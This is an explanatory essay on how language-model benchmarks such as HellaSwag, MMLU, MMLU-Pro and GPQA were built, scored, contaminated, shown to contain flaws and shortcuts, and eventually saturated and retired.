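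The researchers kept the 25,000 ActivityNet and 45,000 WikiHow contexts on which workers agreed most. They drew half of the validation and test items from activities and topics that do not appear in the training split, to see whether models could handle unfamiliar situations.

### The first results and a forecast

HellaSwag appeared in May 2019. People scored 95.6%, BERT-Large 47.3% and GPT 41.7%. The model that had led on SWAG before BERT's release scored 33.3%, down from 59% on SWAG. BERT-Large scored highest of the models tested even though the researchers had filtered the endings against it. They took this as a sign that a dataset hard for BERT was hard for models in general. BERT-Large's accuracy was about five points lower on unfamiliar activities and topics than on familiar ones.

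One of BERT's mistakes shows the kind of error HellaSwag depended on. A WikiHow article advises students to blame technology for unfinished homework. BERT gave a probability of 61.5% to a nonsensical ending full of technological words, about flying at high speed on a plane and needing a traffic report. It gave 29.1% to the correct ending, about teachers having had computer trouble of their own.

The researchers also estimated how much computing it would take to reach the human score. They converted the training time of known models into hours on one graphics card, the RTX 2080 Ti, and fitted a line of the form

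accuracy = a + b · log(GPU-hours)

The extrapolation assumes that every tenfold increase in computing adds the same number of points of accuracy. On that assumption, reaching human accuracy would take 10⁹ GPU-hours, or more than 100,000 years on a single GPU. Zellers and colleagues called the estimate rough and said it held only without algorithmic improvements.

### From 47% to 95%

The improvements took about two months. The table shows selected results from the official leaderboard of Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019), which used the private test split.

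| Date | Model | Overall | ActivityNet | WikiHow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2019 | BERT-Large (Google) | 47.3% | 51.7% | 45.0% |
| July 2019 | Grover-Mega (University of Washington) | 75.4% | 64.8% | 81.2% |
| July 2019 | RoBERTa (Facebook) | 85.2% | 74.6% | 90.9% |
| March 2020 | ALUM (Microsoft) | 85.6% | 77.1% | 90.1% |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 95.3% | 90.1% | 98.0% |
| | People | 95.6% | 94.0% | 96.5% |

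RoBERTa closed almost four-fifths of the gap between BERT-Large and people. It had the same architecture as BERT, but Facebook trained it differently and on far more text, about 160 gigabytes. Fine-tuning on HellaSwag's training split also contributed a lot. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Commonsense in Pre-trained Language Models*, tested RoBERTa on ActivityNet items with cloze scoring and no fine-tuning, and it scored 50.0%. With fine-tuning, it scored 74.6% on items from that source.

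The top score on the leaderboard hardly moved for more than three years after July 2019, but models improved at the test without being trained for it. In May 2020, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* reported that GPT-3 scored 78.1% with one solved example in the prompt, more than the fine-tuned Grover-Mega. In March 2023, the *GPT-4 Technical Report* listed OpenAI's earlier GPT-3.5 at 85.5%, level with the best fine-tuned models, and GPT-4 at 95.3% with ten examples.

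The forecast of 10⁹ GPU-hours is hard to check against GPT-4, because OpenAI's report gives training compute only relative to that model's total. GPT-4 may have used a comparable amount. But the forecast was a badly misleading guide to how long the test would last, since RoBERTa had made most of the possible improvement by that summer.

GPT-4's overall score matched the human score within the margin of error of the human baseline, which was based on about 400 items. On WikiHow, GPT-4 scored slightly higher than people, though the difference could be due to chance. On ActivityNet, it was still 3.9 points behind, a little more than two standard errors. BERT-Large had scored lower on WikiHow than on ActivityNet, but every later model in the table scored higher on WikiHow. One likely reason is that the longer WikiHow endings contain more machine errors, which better models could detect. Another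 is that WikiHow is on the public web, so a model's training data may have included the true endings or very similar articles.

Google found direct evidence that such text affects the score. *Gemini* (2023) reports that Gemini Ultra, the largest model, scored 87.8% with ten examples after Google had removed test data from its training text. Google then trained it for a hundred more steps on web extracts corresponding to HellaSwag's training split, and it scored 96.0% on the validation set with one example, above GPT-4's 92.3%, also with one example. Because the number of examples changed too, the eight-point rise doesn't isolate the effect of the extra training. Still, a developer could apparently move from well behind GPT-4 to ahead of it with very little extra training. Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) had already reported that, among the datasets it checked, only scores on HellaSwag and the humanities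 part of MMLU seemed to have gained from contamination.

Developers of frontier models stopped reporting HellaSwag scores without announcing it, apparently in 2024. LLM Stats, a website that collects published results, lists Claude 3 Opus, which Anthropic released in March 2024, as the highest scorer at 95.4%. GPT-4 is second, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro is third at 93.3%. If developers had kept publishing scores, later and stronger models would almost certainly be among the top scorers. When Anthropic introduced Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, its *Model Card Claude 3 Addendum* highlighted the model's new records on GPQA, MMLU and the programming test HumanEval.

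That same month Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, replaced the tests on its popular leaderboard for open models. Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* explains that models were reaching the human baseline on HellaSwag, MMLU and ARC, and that some newer models showed signs of contamination. HellaSwag's own leaderboard had closed to submissions by November 2024. But developers of open models still use the test, and *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* finds it in the reports for Qwen 2.5, Gemma 3 and OLMo 3.

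### Why this kind of difficulty expires

HellaSwag's items are about shaving, cooking and sharpening knives, and people find them trivial. They were difficult for models because the researchers kept the wrong endings that one model, BERT-Large in early 2019, failed to recognize as wrong. A model with different weaknesses would not necessarily make the same mistakes.

The HellaSwag paper contains an early sign of this. The researchers built versions of the WikiHow items with weaker discriminators and then tested BERT-Large on them. BERT-Large scored 63% on items filtered with BERT-Base, which has about a third as many parameters, and about 41% on items filtered with BERT-Large itself. The researchers found the 63% reassuring because a stronger model had not solved the task. But it also meant that moving up one size within the same model family added about 20 points.

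*Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) tested adversarial filtering on four existing datasets, none of them HellaSwag, using 18 different models in turn as the adversary. Its method deletes items that are easy for the adversary, whereas HellaSwag's replaces individual endings. Stronger adversaries produced harder tests for nearly all models. On MNLI, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering, and none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest adversary. However, the ranking of the models changed with the adversary, and a model did especially badly on items filtered against the pretrained model it was built from. The filter also tended to keep items whose labels people disagreed about.

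If the same holds for HellaSwag, BERT-Large's 47.3% made BERT look worse than it was, and RoBERTa's jump in July 2019 came partly from the items not having been filtered against it. The scores on ActivityNet items fit this idea. Without fine-tuning, RoBERTa led BERT-Large by 10.5 points in the tests by Zhou and colleagues, not much more than its 7.8-point lead on SWAG, which wasn't filtered against either model. With fine-tuning, its lead on HellaSwag's ActivityNet items grew to 23 points. Since the discriminator was a fine-tuned BERT, the filter would have removed the very clues that BERT could learn from training items. RoBERTa may also have learned more from the same data, so the comparison is only suggestive.

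The age of the wrong endings matters as much as the choice of adversary. GPT generated them in a style that later models could easily distinguish from human writing, and nobody has updated them since. As models got better at predicting text, they assigned incoherent endings lower probabilities relative to the real ones, so they could score higher without understanding everyday life any better. Errors in the items and results from tests with the context removed raise further doubts about what the high scores measure.

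### The plan to rebuild the test

Zellers and colleagues expected models to solve HellaSwag. They proposed that researchers collect a new dataset in the same format each time models caught up, using the best generator and the best discriminator of the day. They argued that benchmarks for common sense cannot be static, and that people should consider the underlying task solved only when this cycle becomes impossible.

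The cycle ran once, from SWAG to HellaSwag. Zellers and colleagues did not make a third version filtered against RoBERTa or GPT-3, and their leaderboard used the same test items from 2019 until it closed. Other researchers tried related methods. *CODAH* (2019), published a month before HellaSwag, had people write adversarial questions. After fine-tuning, BERT scored 67.5% on it, and 52.2% when it saw only the answers, so human writers had also left clues. Phang and colleagues describe two later datasets, ANLI and AdversarialQA, for which people wrote items while a model tried to answer them, and earned rewards when it failed. They also describe a platform by Kiela and colleagues for collecting such items continuously, which came closest to the proposed cycle but relied on human writers and did not renew HellaSwag.

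*HellaSwag-Pro* (2025) reused the name and introduced a new set of Chinese items, for which annotators picked the most confusing wrong options. It aimed to test whether models' common sense is robust. The items left the best models little room to improve, with GPT-4o averaging about 90% on them and Gemini 1.5 Pro about 89%.

Cost probably discouraged a true rebuild, since HellaSwag had needed several rounds of paid checking. Models' scores on a new edition also could not have been compared with older models' scores on earlier editions. The findings of Phang and colleagues suggest that a test filtered against the leading model would have been unfair to that model, a serious flaw in a benchmark meant to rank the leaders.

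The method also has a deeper problem, because it needs a generator fluent enough to fool the best models but flawed enough for people to spot its endings. ActivityNet nearly failed this condition in 2019, when people could pick the true ending only 60% of the time before the human checks. A much better generator would often write endings that make sense, and workers would have to reject most of them. Zellers and colleagues wrote that common-sense inference would stay unsolved until text generation was solved. But if better generators made the test impossible to rebuild, that would show only that models can write plausible endings. They might still make mistakes about everyday situations that a choice among four short endings cannot reveal.

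## What high scores on the older tests showed

Zellers and colleagues designed HellaSwag to test inference about everyday events, and few of its items depend on a fact that a model could look up. It is therefore a poor fit for the distinction people often draw between older benchmarks as tests of recall and newer ones as tests of reasoning. MMLU fits that distinction fairly well because it consists of exam questions. The main doubt about HellaSwag scores is that models may have identified the right endings from flaws in the wrong ones.

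### Four ways to get an item right

One HellaSwag item, labeled "Roof shingle removal", describes a man sitting on a roof. In the right ending, he starts pulling up roofing. In the wrong ones, he wraps a pair of skis, holds a Rubik's cube or rips off "level tiles". An MMLU item describes a patient with low blood calcium after thyroid removal, during which the surgeon had to tie off several bleeding vessels. It asks which damaged vessel explains the low calcium. A model could get either item right in four ways.

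| Way | Roof item | Calcium item |
|---|---|---|
| Remembering the item | The model saw the item, or the video caption behind it, in training | The model saw the question and its answer in training |
| Recalling a fact | Of little use, as no textbook covers what this man did next | The parathyroid glands control calcium, and a branch of the thyrocervical trunk feeds them |
| Exploiting a flaw in the options | "Level tiles" is odd English | The right option might stand out by its length or wording |
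| Inferring the answer | A man on a roof during shingle removal is probably there to remove shingles | Low calcium after neck surgery points to the parathyroids, so their blood supply is probably damaged |

Models often use these methods together. The calcium item, for example, requires recalled facts and a short inference that connects them. A correct answer looks the same however the model reached it, so researchers remove the information that one method depends on and measure how far the score falls.

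In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) tested whether models had memorized items from HellaSwag, MMLU and ARC. One of their prompts lists the right answer under all four letters, so a model can beat guessing only if it has memorized the correct letter. The four open models they tested almost never beat guessing. This is good evidence that those models had not memorized the letters, but they might still have seen the items' source text in training. A model trained on a WikiHow article, for example, could recognize its true ending among the four options without having seen the answer key. Gemini Ultra scored higher after extra training on related web text, which suggests that this kind of exposure can help.

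### HellaSwag with the context removed

Balepur and colleagues also hid the question and showed the models only the options. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and test, the score was still clearly above what a model would get by always choosing the most common letter. The highest score was 58.5%, by Llama 2 70B on HellaSwag. HellaSwag is the only one of the three tests in which people wrote the right answers and a model wrote the wrong ones, so differences in style can reveal the answer. *How Reasonable are Common-Sense Reasoning Tasks* (Trichelair, Emami and colleagues, 2019) found this weakness in SWAG, as did Zellers and colleagues. In the 2019 paper's experiment, BERT scored 10.9 points higher when it saw the context, which Trichelair, Emami and colleagues took as a sign of some real understanding.

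*Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* repeats the experiment on all 10,042 HellaSwag validation items with ten newer models, eight of them small. On average, 68% of the models' answers stayed the same when the researchers removed the context, and about 65% did when they replaced it with Latin filler text. The table gives some of the results, with endings-only scores added up from the paper's breakdown of right and wrong answers.

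| Model | Scoring | With context | Endings only | Same answer both times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleias 1B | Cloze | 41% | 34% | 69% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Cloze | 62% | 47% | 69% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | Cloze | 84% | 62% | 71% |
| OLMo 2 32B | Cloze | 87% | 65% | 74% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | Written answer | 92% | 70% | 70% |
| OLMo 2 32B | Written answer | 86% | 50% | 50% |

These results weaken HellaSwag's construct validity, because a high score is supposed to be evidence that a model can infer what happens next from a description. Under cloze scoring, OLMo 2 scores 40 points above chance when it sees only the endings and 62 points above chance when it also sees the context, so nearly two-thirds of its advantage over guessing doesn't depend on the context. Comparisons between models are affected too. OLMo 2, one of the strongest models, leads Pleias 1B, the weakest, by 46 points with the context and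 by 31 without it, so most of the gap remains when neither model sees the context.

The researchers conclude that the context plays no decisive role in about 68% of cases. That figure is weaker evidence about the models than it seems, because even a model with excellent inference would give many of the same answers without the context if the test's wrong options were weak. Suppose a model understood every context and scored 100%, and could also pick the right ending 65% of the time from the endings alone, as OLMo 2 can. Exactly 65% of its answers would stay the same without the context, which is close to the average in the study. The share of unchanged answers also depends on the scoring method. When OLMo 2 wrote out its choice, its score with the context was about the same as under cloze scoring, but only half of its answers stayed the same when the context was removed.

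Giving the same wrong answer with and without the context is better evidence of a failure to infer, because the context didn't help. Pleias 1B did this on 41% of the items, and OLMo 2 did it on 9% under cloze scoring.

A model that succeeds without the context may also be using inference, because it may be able to work out the missing question from the options. Balepur and colleagues asked models to invent a question from the options and then answer it. They examined 43 ARC cases in which Llama 2 chose the right answer and its invented question had an answer among the options. In 42% of them, the invented question meant the same as the original. On HellaSwag, three of the four models scored higher this way than when they chose directly from the endings. The researchers think this strategy explains only part of the options-only scores and that surface clues could account for the rest.

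The 22 points that OLMo 2 gains from the context may also overstate how well it understands the scene. A model can reject the endings with the skis and the Rubik's cube because they have nothing to do with roofs, without understanding what the man is doing. Matching topics uses the context, but it is a much simpler skill than the one HellaSwag was meant to test.

### What is wrong with the items

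To see what might give the right endings away, *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to check every validation item for a list of flaws. Two people then checked 100 of the items, so readers can judge how far to trust each figure.

| Flaw | Share of all items | Agreement between the two people |
|---|---|---|
| Language errors in at least one wrong option | 68.6% | 73% |
| At least one implausible wrong option | 85.1% | 40% |
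| Language errors in the context | 30.9% | 78% |
| Language errors in the right option | 24.1% | 86% |
| Several correct options | 8.0% | 7% (overlap between the options they listed) |

The most striking figure, 85.1% for implausible options, is among the least reliable. The instructions defined an implausible option as one that is garbled or nonsensical regardless of context, yet the two people agreed about this on only 40 of the 100 items. One of them agreed with Gemini on 79 items and the other on 47. The 8.0% figure for several correct options is even less reliable, and the researchers call that judgment largely subjective. The figures for language errors are more reliable.

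An item also counts as flawed if even one of its three wrong options is bad. Ruling out one option raises the chance of a lucky guess from 25% to 33%, still far below the 65% that OLMo 2 scores without the context, so many items must have two or three bad options, or clues that the list did not cover. One such clue is length. Llama 3.2 1B scored 72% when the right ending was the longest and 59% when it was not.

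Llama 3.2 1B scored 65% on HellaSwag items with language errors in the wrong options, which implies about 55% on the rest. The errors may not cause the whole difference, because they are more common in the WikiHow items, which are easier for models anyway. Other flaws lower scores. The same model scored only 52% on items with language errors in the right ending. On balance, HellaSwag's flaws probably inflate scores.

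A different format can remove most of these clues. Winogrande, another test of common sense, offers two one-word options. The model Gemma 3 12B scored 49.8% on it without the question, which is chance level, and only 58.9% with the question.

### Asking the same thing in another way

*HellaSwag-Pro* keeps the everyday knowledge in each item but changes the form of the question, on the assumption that a model that really has the knowledge should still answer correctly. It uses seven variants of each of 1,600 original items, some in Chinese and some in English.

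In one original, a woman bends down and grabs a barbell, and the right ending has her lift it over her head. The variants:

- describe the scene in other words;
- give the ending and ask what came before;
- ask why she did it;
- ask for the right order of the sentences;
- alter the scene so that a different ending becomes correct;
- ask what she will *not* do;
- alter the scene so that no ending fits, and add "none of the above" as the right answer.

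On the English items, GPT-4o fell from 88.6% on the originals to 70.2% on the variants, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 85.1% to 66.0%. People scored about 96% on both. All 41 models in the study did worse on the variants when they answered directly. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 scored six points higher than the 8-billion-parameter version on the English originals, but only one point higher on the variants. This comparison is the best evidence here that a higher HellaSwag score does not necessarily mean an equal gain in usable common sense.

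But some of the variants have flaws of their own. On the "will not" questions the models averaged 9.0%, far below the 25% expected from guessing, so something must have steered them towards wrong answers. The paper's example suggests it was grammar. The correct option, "swings and lands in her arms", doesn't follow grammatically from "The lady will not", while two of the wrong options do. The study used cloze scoring for open models that answered directly, and that method penalizes ungrammatical continuations. In the example of an altered scene, the woman decides against lifting the barbell, yet the ending marked correct is again that she swings and lands in her arms. People evidently worked out which answers were expected, so the items are solvable, but a model that fails them may still have good common sense.

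The way the researchers prompted the models also accounted for much of the original shortfall. Open models averaged 44% on the English variants when they answered directly, and 62% when they were given three worked examples and told to reason in English first. The examples may have shown the conventions of each variant, or the reasoning may have helped the models apply knowledge they already had.

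### MMLU and its answer key

MMLU is much closer to a recall test. *MMLU-Pro* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) compared models' scores when they answered at once and when they wrote out their reasoning first. On MMLU, reasoning raised GPT-4o's score by only 1.5 points, to 88.7%, and lowered Llama 3 8B's by 3.9 points. GPT-4o was too near the top to gain much, but Llama 3 8B, at 66.6%, had plenty of room. If most questions took several steps, writing the steps down should have helped it. Models can still make a short inference without writing it down, though, and questions like the one about calcium require one.

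MMLU's flaws are mainly in its questions and answer key. For *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) had 14 experts check 100 questions from each of the test's 57 subjects, and published the result as MMLU-Redux. From this sample they estimate that 6.49% of all MMLU questions contain an error. Of the 100 virology questions, 57 contained an error, including 33 with a wrong answer in the key. Other questions cannot be answered as written, such as one in econometrics that refers to an "equation 16" it doesn't include. In college chemistry, careless copying turned part of some questions into option A and dropped option D.

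Errors in the questions can change how models rank, though the most striking example involves small differences in score. Llama 3.1 405B ranked 16th in virology on all the questions and tied for first with three other models on the sound ones. Its original score was only three points below the best. Only 43 of the sampled virology questions were sound, so each was worth more than two points.

Errors in the answer key can also reveal memorized questions. A model that is good at the subject should give a different answer when the key is wrong, so a matching answer suggests that the question and its listed answer were in the training data. Gema and colleagues found that some models did as well or better on flawed questions in professional law and formal logic as on sound ones, and they suggest memorization as a possible cause. But some flawed questions are just unclear or have two right answers,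 and a model can match the key on those without having memorized it.

Wang and colleagues suspected that answer-key errors were also lowering the best models' scores, which had barely moved from GPT-4's 86.4% in the year after March 2023. MMLU-Redux's estimate that 6.5% of the questions are flawed supports this only in part. At that error rate, a model that knew everything would still score at least 93.5%, so the errors can account for at most about half of the points the leading models were missing.

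### What MMLU-Pro changed

Wang and colleagues built MMLU-Pro because scores on MMLU had stopped rising. They ran eight small models on MMLU and removed the 5,886 questions (42%) that more than four of them answered correctly. They added harder questions from a website of science problems and from two collections of university-level problems. GPT-4 Turbo then wrote six more wrong options for each question, to make ten. Experts checked the results, using Gemini 1.5 Pro to flag suspicious options. In the questions taken from MMLU alone, they found 1,953 correct options that had been labeled wrong. The finished test has 12,032 questions, 83% of which have ten options.

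GPT-4o scored 72.6% on MMLU-Pro, 16 points below its 88.7% on MMLU. Fewer lucky guesses explain little of this drop. A model would score 88.7% on a four-option test if it could answer about 85% of the questions and guessed the rest at random. With ten options, it would score 86.4%, only 2.3 points lower. The rest of the drop must come from harder questions and more tempting wrong options, and the study does not separate those two effects.

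MMLU-Pro also separated models better than MMLU in 2024. GPT-4o led GPT-4 Turbo by about nine points on MMLU-Pro, compared with two or less on MMLU. MMLU-Pro depends more on reasoning, since GPT-4o gained 19.1 points by writing out its steps, but it still mixes recall and inference. Experts who reviewed 120 of GPT-4o's mistakes attributed 39% to faulty reasoning, 35% to missing knowledge and 12% to miscalculation. *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2025) scores each MMLU-Pro question and uses the scores to split the test into a reasoning part and a memory part.

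MMLU-Pro left room for higher scores for about two years. On September 1, 2026, the *MMLU Pro leaderboard* (2026) from Vals AI, a company that tests models, showed Claude Fable 5.1 first with 92.4%, Claude Opus 5 second with 91.6%, and the fifth model at 90.2%. With 12,032 questions, a gap of 0.7 points is enough to be statistically significant, so the test can still barely separate first from second if sampling error is the only concern. The saturation index of Akhtar and colleagues, which treats large tests more cautiously, is 0.72, or "high". Vals AI has archived the benchmark, and *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the methodology page of Artificial Analysis, another independent tester, lists it among "legacy evaluations".

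### From a flawed test to a missing ability

Critics of the older benchmarks sometimes go from flaws in a test to a verdict on the models. Applied to HellaSwag, the argument has four steps:

1. Models scored high on HellaSwag.
2. HellaSwag's flaws let a model get many items right without inferring anything from the context.
3. So the high scores do not show that the models could infer.
4. So the models could not infer.

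The first step is true. The endings-only results support the second step for "many" but not for "all". The third step mostly follows, but a very high score is still some evidence, because no model in these studies scored above 70% from the endings alone.

The fourth step doesn't follow from the third. Someone who passes an exam after seeing leaked questions may still know the subject, and the pass mark is simply no help in finding out. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, makes the point exact:

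odds of ability after the score = odds before × P(high score | ability) / P(high score | no ability)

How strongly a high score suggests an ability depends on a ratio, which is the chance that a model with the ability scores high divided by the chance that a model without it does. On a sound test, models without the ability rarely score high, so the ratio is large and a high score is strong evidence. Flaws that help those models bring the ratio down towards 1, where a high score is no evidence either way. A high score would be evidence against the ability only if the ratio fell below 1, which would require a test on which models with the ability do worse than models without it.

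Flawed questions can also make models seem to know less than they do. The ten leading models that Gema and colleagues compared scored between 55% and 60% on MMLU's virology questions, but between 86% and 93% on the ones without flaws.

Researchers can show that models lack an ability only if the models fail sound items that require it and that people can answer. HellaSwag-Pro's simpler variants come closest to meeting this standard. HellaSwag-Pro reports that models did well on reworded scenes, questions about reasons and sentence ordering, but had more trouble inferring what came before an event. This suggests that the ability was uneven in 2024 models rather than absent.

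A HellaSwag score near 95% showed that a model could tell a coherent account of an everyday activity from nonsense written by a 2018 language model, which BERT could not do reliably. Unless the model had read the source texts, it was probably also using the contexts, since 95% is far above the endings-only scores. GPT-4's endings-only score is unknown, though, and may have been higher than 70%. A model could also have used the contexts either to match topics or to work out what would happen next, and HellaSwag cannot distinguish the two.

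A high MMLU score showed more, because recall of academic facts is a large part of what the test is meant to measure. GPT-4o scored 88.7%, so it could answer most exam questions across 57 subjects, and memorized items are unlikely to account for all of that. It also scored 72.6% on MMLU-Pro, which drops the easiest questions and has a chance level of about 10%, and that is far too high to be explained by guessing.

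## GPQA and difficulty drawn from expert knowledge

HellaSwag was hard because one language model could not tell its wrong endings from the right ones, and it became easy once later models could. In late 2023 David Rein and seven co-authors released GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A), a test whose difficulty comes from expert knowledge. They wanted science questions that specialists can answer but clever outsiders cannot, even with a search engine.

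### Specialists, checkers and outsiders

A specialist in biology, chemistry or physics wrote each GPQA question, with one correct answer and three wrong ones. A second specialist in the same field tried to answer it, and the writer could revise it once before a third specialist tried it. Three people highly trained in other fields also tried each question with full use of the web. They spent more than 35 minutes per question on average and could earn large bonuses for correct answers. Experts earned almost $100 an hour, and the project cost about $120,000.

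The finished test has 448 questions. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (Zollicoffer, Vu and colleagues, 2026) gives the original results as 65% for specialists, 34% for non-specialists and 39% for GPT-4, which was OpenAI's best model at the time. The non-specialists scored only nine points above chance.

The 65% measures how often a specialist's answer matched the question writer's, across all the questions the makers collected, including those they later discarded. In a quarter of the disagreements, the specialist later described a mistake of their own. Counting those cases as agreement gives 65 + 0.25 × 35, or about 74%. The other 26% could come from faulty questions or from specialists who did not notice their own mistakes.

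Most published GPQA scores come from Diamond, a subset of 198 questions. A question could be included only if both specialists who checked it answered correctly, or if one did and the other made a clear mistake. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* explains that it also had to be one that no more than one of the three people from outside the field answered correctly.

The rule is looser than it sounds because it relies on only three outsiders. If all three guessed blindly, an item would pass 84% of the time. An item that 60% of such outsiders could solve would still pass about 35% of the time. Diamond may therefore contain some questions that many capable outsiders could answer.

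The rule also makes the original answers unreliable as a human baseline for Diamond, because the makers used those answers to pick the questions. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* lists 65% and 34% beside Diamond, but these figures describe the larger collection. Comparing a model's Diamond score with the 65% figure therefore means comparing results on different sets of questions.

### An invented question

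This invented question imitates GPQA's chemistry questions but is probably easier than most of them. A compound with the formula C₈H₈O gives a yellow precipitate with iodine and sodium hydroxide. A chemist treats the compound with a peroxyacid and then boils the product in dilute acid. Which two substances form?

| Option | Substances | How a solver arrives there |
|---|---|---|
| A | Benzoic acid and methanol | Right compound, but the new oxygen atom goes in on the wrong side |
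| B | Phenol and acetic acid | Correct |
| C | Benzyl alcohol and formic acid | Starts from phenylacetaldehyde, which has the same formula |
| D | 4-methylphenol and formic acid | Starts from 4-methylbenzaldehyde, which also has the same formula |

The solver first has to recognize the precipitate as iodoform, a sign of a methyl group next to a carbonyl group (a carbon atom double-bonded to oxygen). The formula has so few hydrogen atoms that the rest is almost certainly a benzene ring, which makes the compound acetophenone. A peroxyacid inserts an oxygen atom between the carbonyl group and the ring, because the ring moves to the oxygen more readily than the methyl group. This produces phenyl acetate, which hot acid splits into phenol and acetic acid.

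Each step uses a fact that anyone can find online, but an outsider has to know which facts to look for. Someone who reads about peroxyacids but doesn't learn that the two sides of the molecule compete will choose between A and B more or less at random.

### Knowledge or reasoning

Vals AI describes GPQA as a test of deep understanding and reasoning rather than recall or search. From the New World's *GPQA is not a reasoning benchmark* argues nearly the opposite. It claims that GPQA's makers kept the questions that bright generalists fail, and that generalists fail them because they lack narrow expertise.

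The outsiders could reason, so their failures do not point to a general weakness in reasoning. Being able to search the web for half an hour helped them surprisingly little, which suggests that missing facts were not the only obstacle. They probably lacked a sense of which facts apply and practice in combining them. Keeping the questions that outsiders fail favors both obscure facts and long chains of inference, without distinguishing between them.

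Models can help separate them. Some developers offer the same model with and without extended reasoning, in which it works through a problem at length before answering. Vals AI ran several models both ways on Diamond.

| Model | Without extended reasoning | With extended reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 Fast | 62.1% | 85.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 67.4% | 75.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 79.6% | 85.9% |
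| Gemini 2.5 Flash (September 2025) | 81.6% | 76.5% |

Three of the four models gained between 6 and 23 points with extra reasoning, even though Vals AI already tells every model to reason step by step. On MMLU, writing out the steps had raised GPT-4o's score by only 1.5 points. Gemini scored lower with extra reasoning, perhaps because of a difference in settings. The table is good evidence that extra reasoning helps models answer many Diamond questions, although all four models answered most of the questions correctly without it.

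Longer reasoning may also help a model recall facts. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Demystifying Scientific Problem-Solving in LLMs by Probing Knowledge and Reasoning*, using a suite of ten science tests that includes GPQA. They had a strong model, DeepSeek-R1, extract the facts used in other models' written solutions, and put those facts in the prompt. With the facts, ordinary models did at least 10% better than versions of themselves that had been trained to reason. The researchers conclude that retrieving the right knowledge is a major bottleneck.

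That conclusion is a little strong, because a list of the relevant facts also shows which facts are relevant, and working that out is much of the difficulty in a question like the one about acetophenone. When both kinds of model received the same facts, the reasoning models did better, so knowledge was not all that mattered. Facts taken from a reasoning model's solutions also helped the ordinary model even when it already had that knowledge, apparently because it had failed to recall it.

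The balance between knowledge and reasoning differs by subject. *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (2025) reports that all the early reasoning models it tested on GPQA Diamond did more than 25% better in physics than in biology and chemistry. The models wrote the most on chemistry questions, but longer answers in chemistry and biology were no more accurate. This may be because the solution to a physics problem often follows from a few principles that every model knows, whereas a model that has never learned how a reagent behaves cannot work it out by thinking longer. But weak spatial reasoning about molecules would produce the same pattern in chemistry, and the study does not separate the two explanations.

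The same study found that an ordinary model nearly matches a reasoning model's average score if it gets five attempts and a perfect judge picks the best. The researchers took this as a sign that ordinary models can often find the right line of reasoning. But on a four-option test, five random guesses include the right answer 76% of the time, so some of the five-attempt score is due to luck.

### The four options

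GPQA is still multiple choice, and older tests showed how much the options can give away. The risk is smaller with GPQA because specialists wrote the wrong options and its makers took deliberate steps to avoid such clues. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to pick the right option on tests made without that care, without seeing the question. It scored 87% on HellaSwag and 39% on MMLU. It also scored 34%, where guessing would earn 10%, on SuperGPQA, a larger test that other researchers wrote with help from language models. SuperGPQA borrowed GPQA's name and idea but not its expensive procedure, so this score should not count against GPQA.

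Even a clear options-only result for GPQA would need interpreting. A model given only the answer options can sometimes work out the question from them, and *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) does not count that as a shortcut.

Chandak and colleagues provide better evidence on how models perform without the answer options. They selected 126 Diamond items that had a single right answer and that two people judged specific enough to answer without options. They gave models only the question and had another model check each reply against the key. This method agreed with human graders about as well as two humans agreed with each other. Scores fell by more than 20%, and the best model reached 60%.

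Lucky guesses explain part of the fall. With four options, a model that knew 60% of the answers and guessed the rest would score 70%, so guessing adds about ten points. Models also use the options to catch mistakes. The researchers noticed that a model typically solves the problem first and, if its answer is not on the list, tries again or checks the options one by one. Scientists have no such list when they ask a model a question, so a Diamond score overstates how often it would answer the same question correctly for them. The models in the study date from 2025 or earlier, and the best current ones would presumably do much better.

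Models might also have seen the questions in training, since anyone can find them online. *VeRA* (2026) offers weak reassurance. It produced 871 variants of the 198 Diamond items, and 16 models averaged 79.3% on the originals and 79.4% on the variants. Models that had memorized the exact wording should have done worse on the variants. But language models validated the new answers, which may have favored variants that models find easy, and *VeRA* itself declines to treat the result as a test of familiarity.

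### From 31% to 96%

The table follows Diamond scores on the leaderboard of Vals AI, which ran all of these models itself.

| Model | Released | Diamond score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30.6% |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 50.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | October 2024 | 59.3% |
| o1 | December 2024 | 73.2% |
| o3 | April 2025 | 84.1% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 85.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 91.7% |
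| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | February 2026 | 95.5% |

OpenAI's o1, one of the first reasoning models, scored 14 points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet but missed a quarter of the questions. Models took another year to pass 90%.

By September 1, 2026, the top five models on the Vals AI leaderboard were within 1.5 points of each other. That gap equals three questions on the 198-item test and is well inside the margin of error. Akhtar and colleagues' saturation index is 0.97 for these scores, up from 0.88 for the five scores they had listed. Artificial Analysis has since measured 96.3% for GPT-6 Astra.

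Evaluators then retired GPQA. Vals AI archived it as saturated and no longer runs it on new models. Artificial Analysis (2026) still gave it a 6% weight in the combined index announced in June, but removed it on September 4, calling it "an exceptional scientific reasoning evaluation that has now been saturated". The index now includes more tests with private questions, which developers cannot train on.

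### Developers' scores against independent runs

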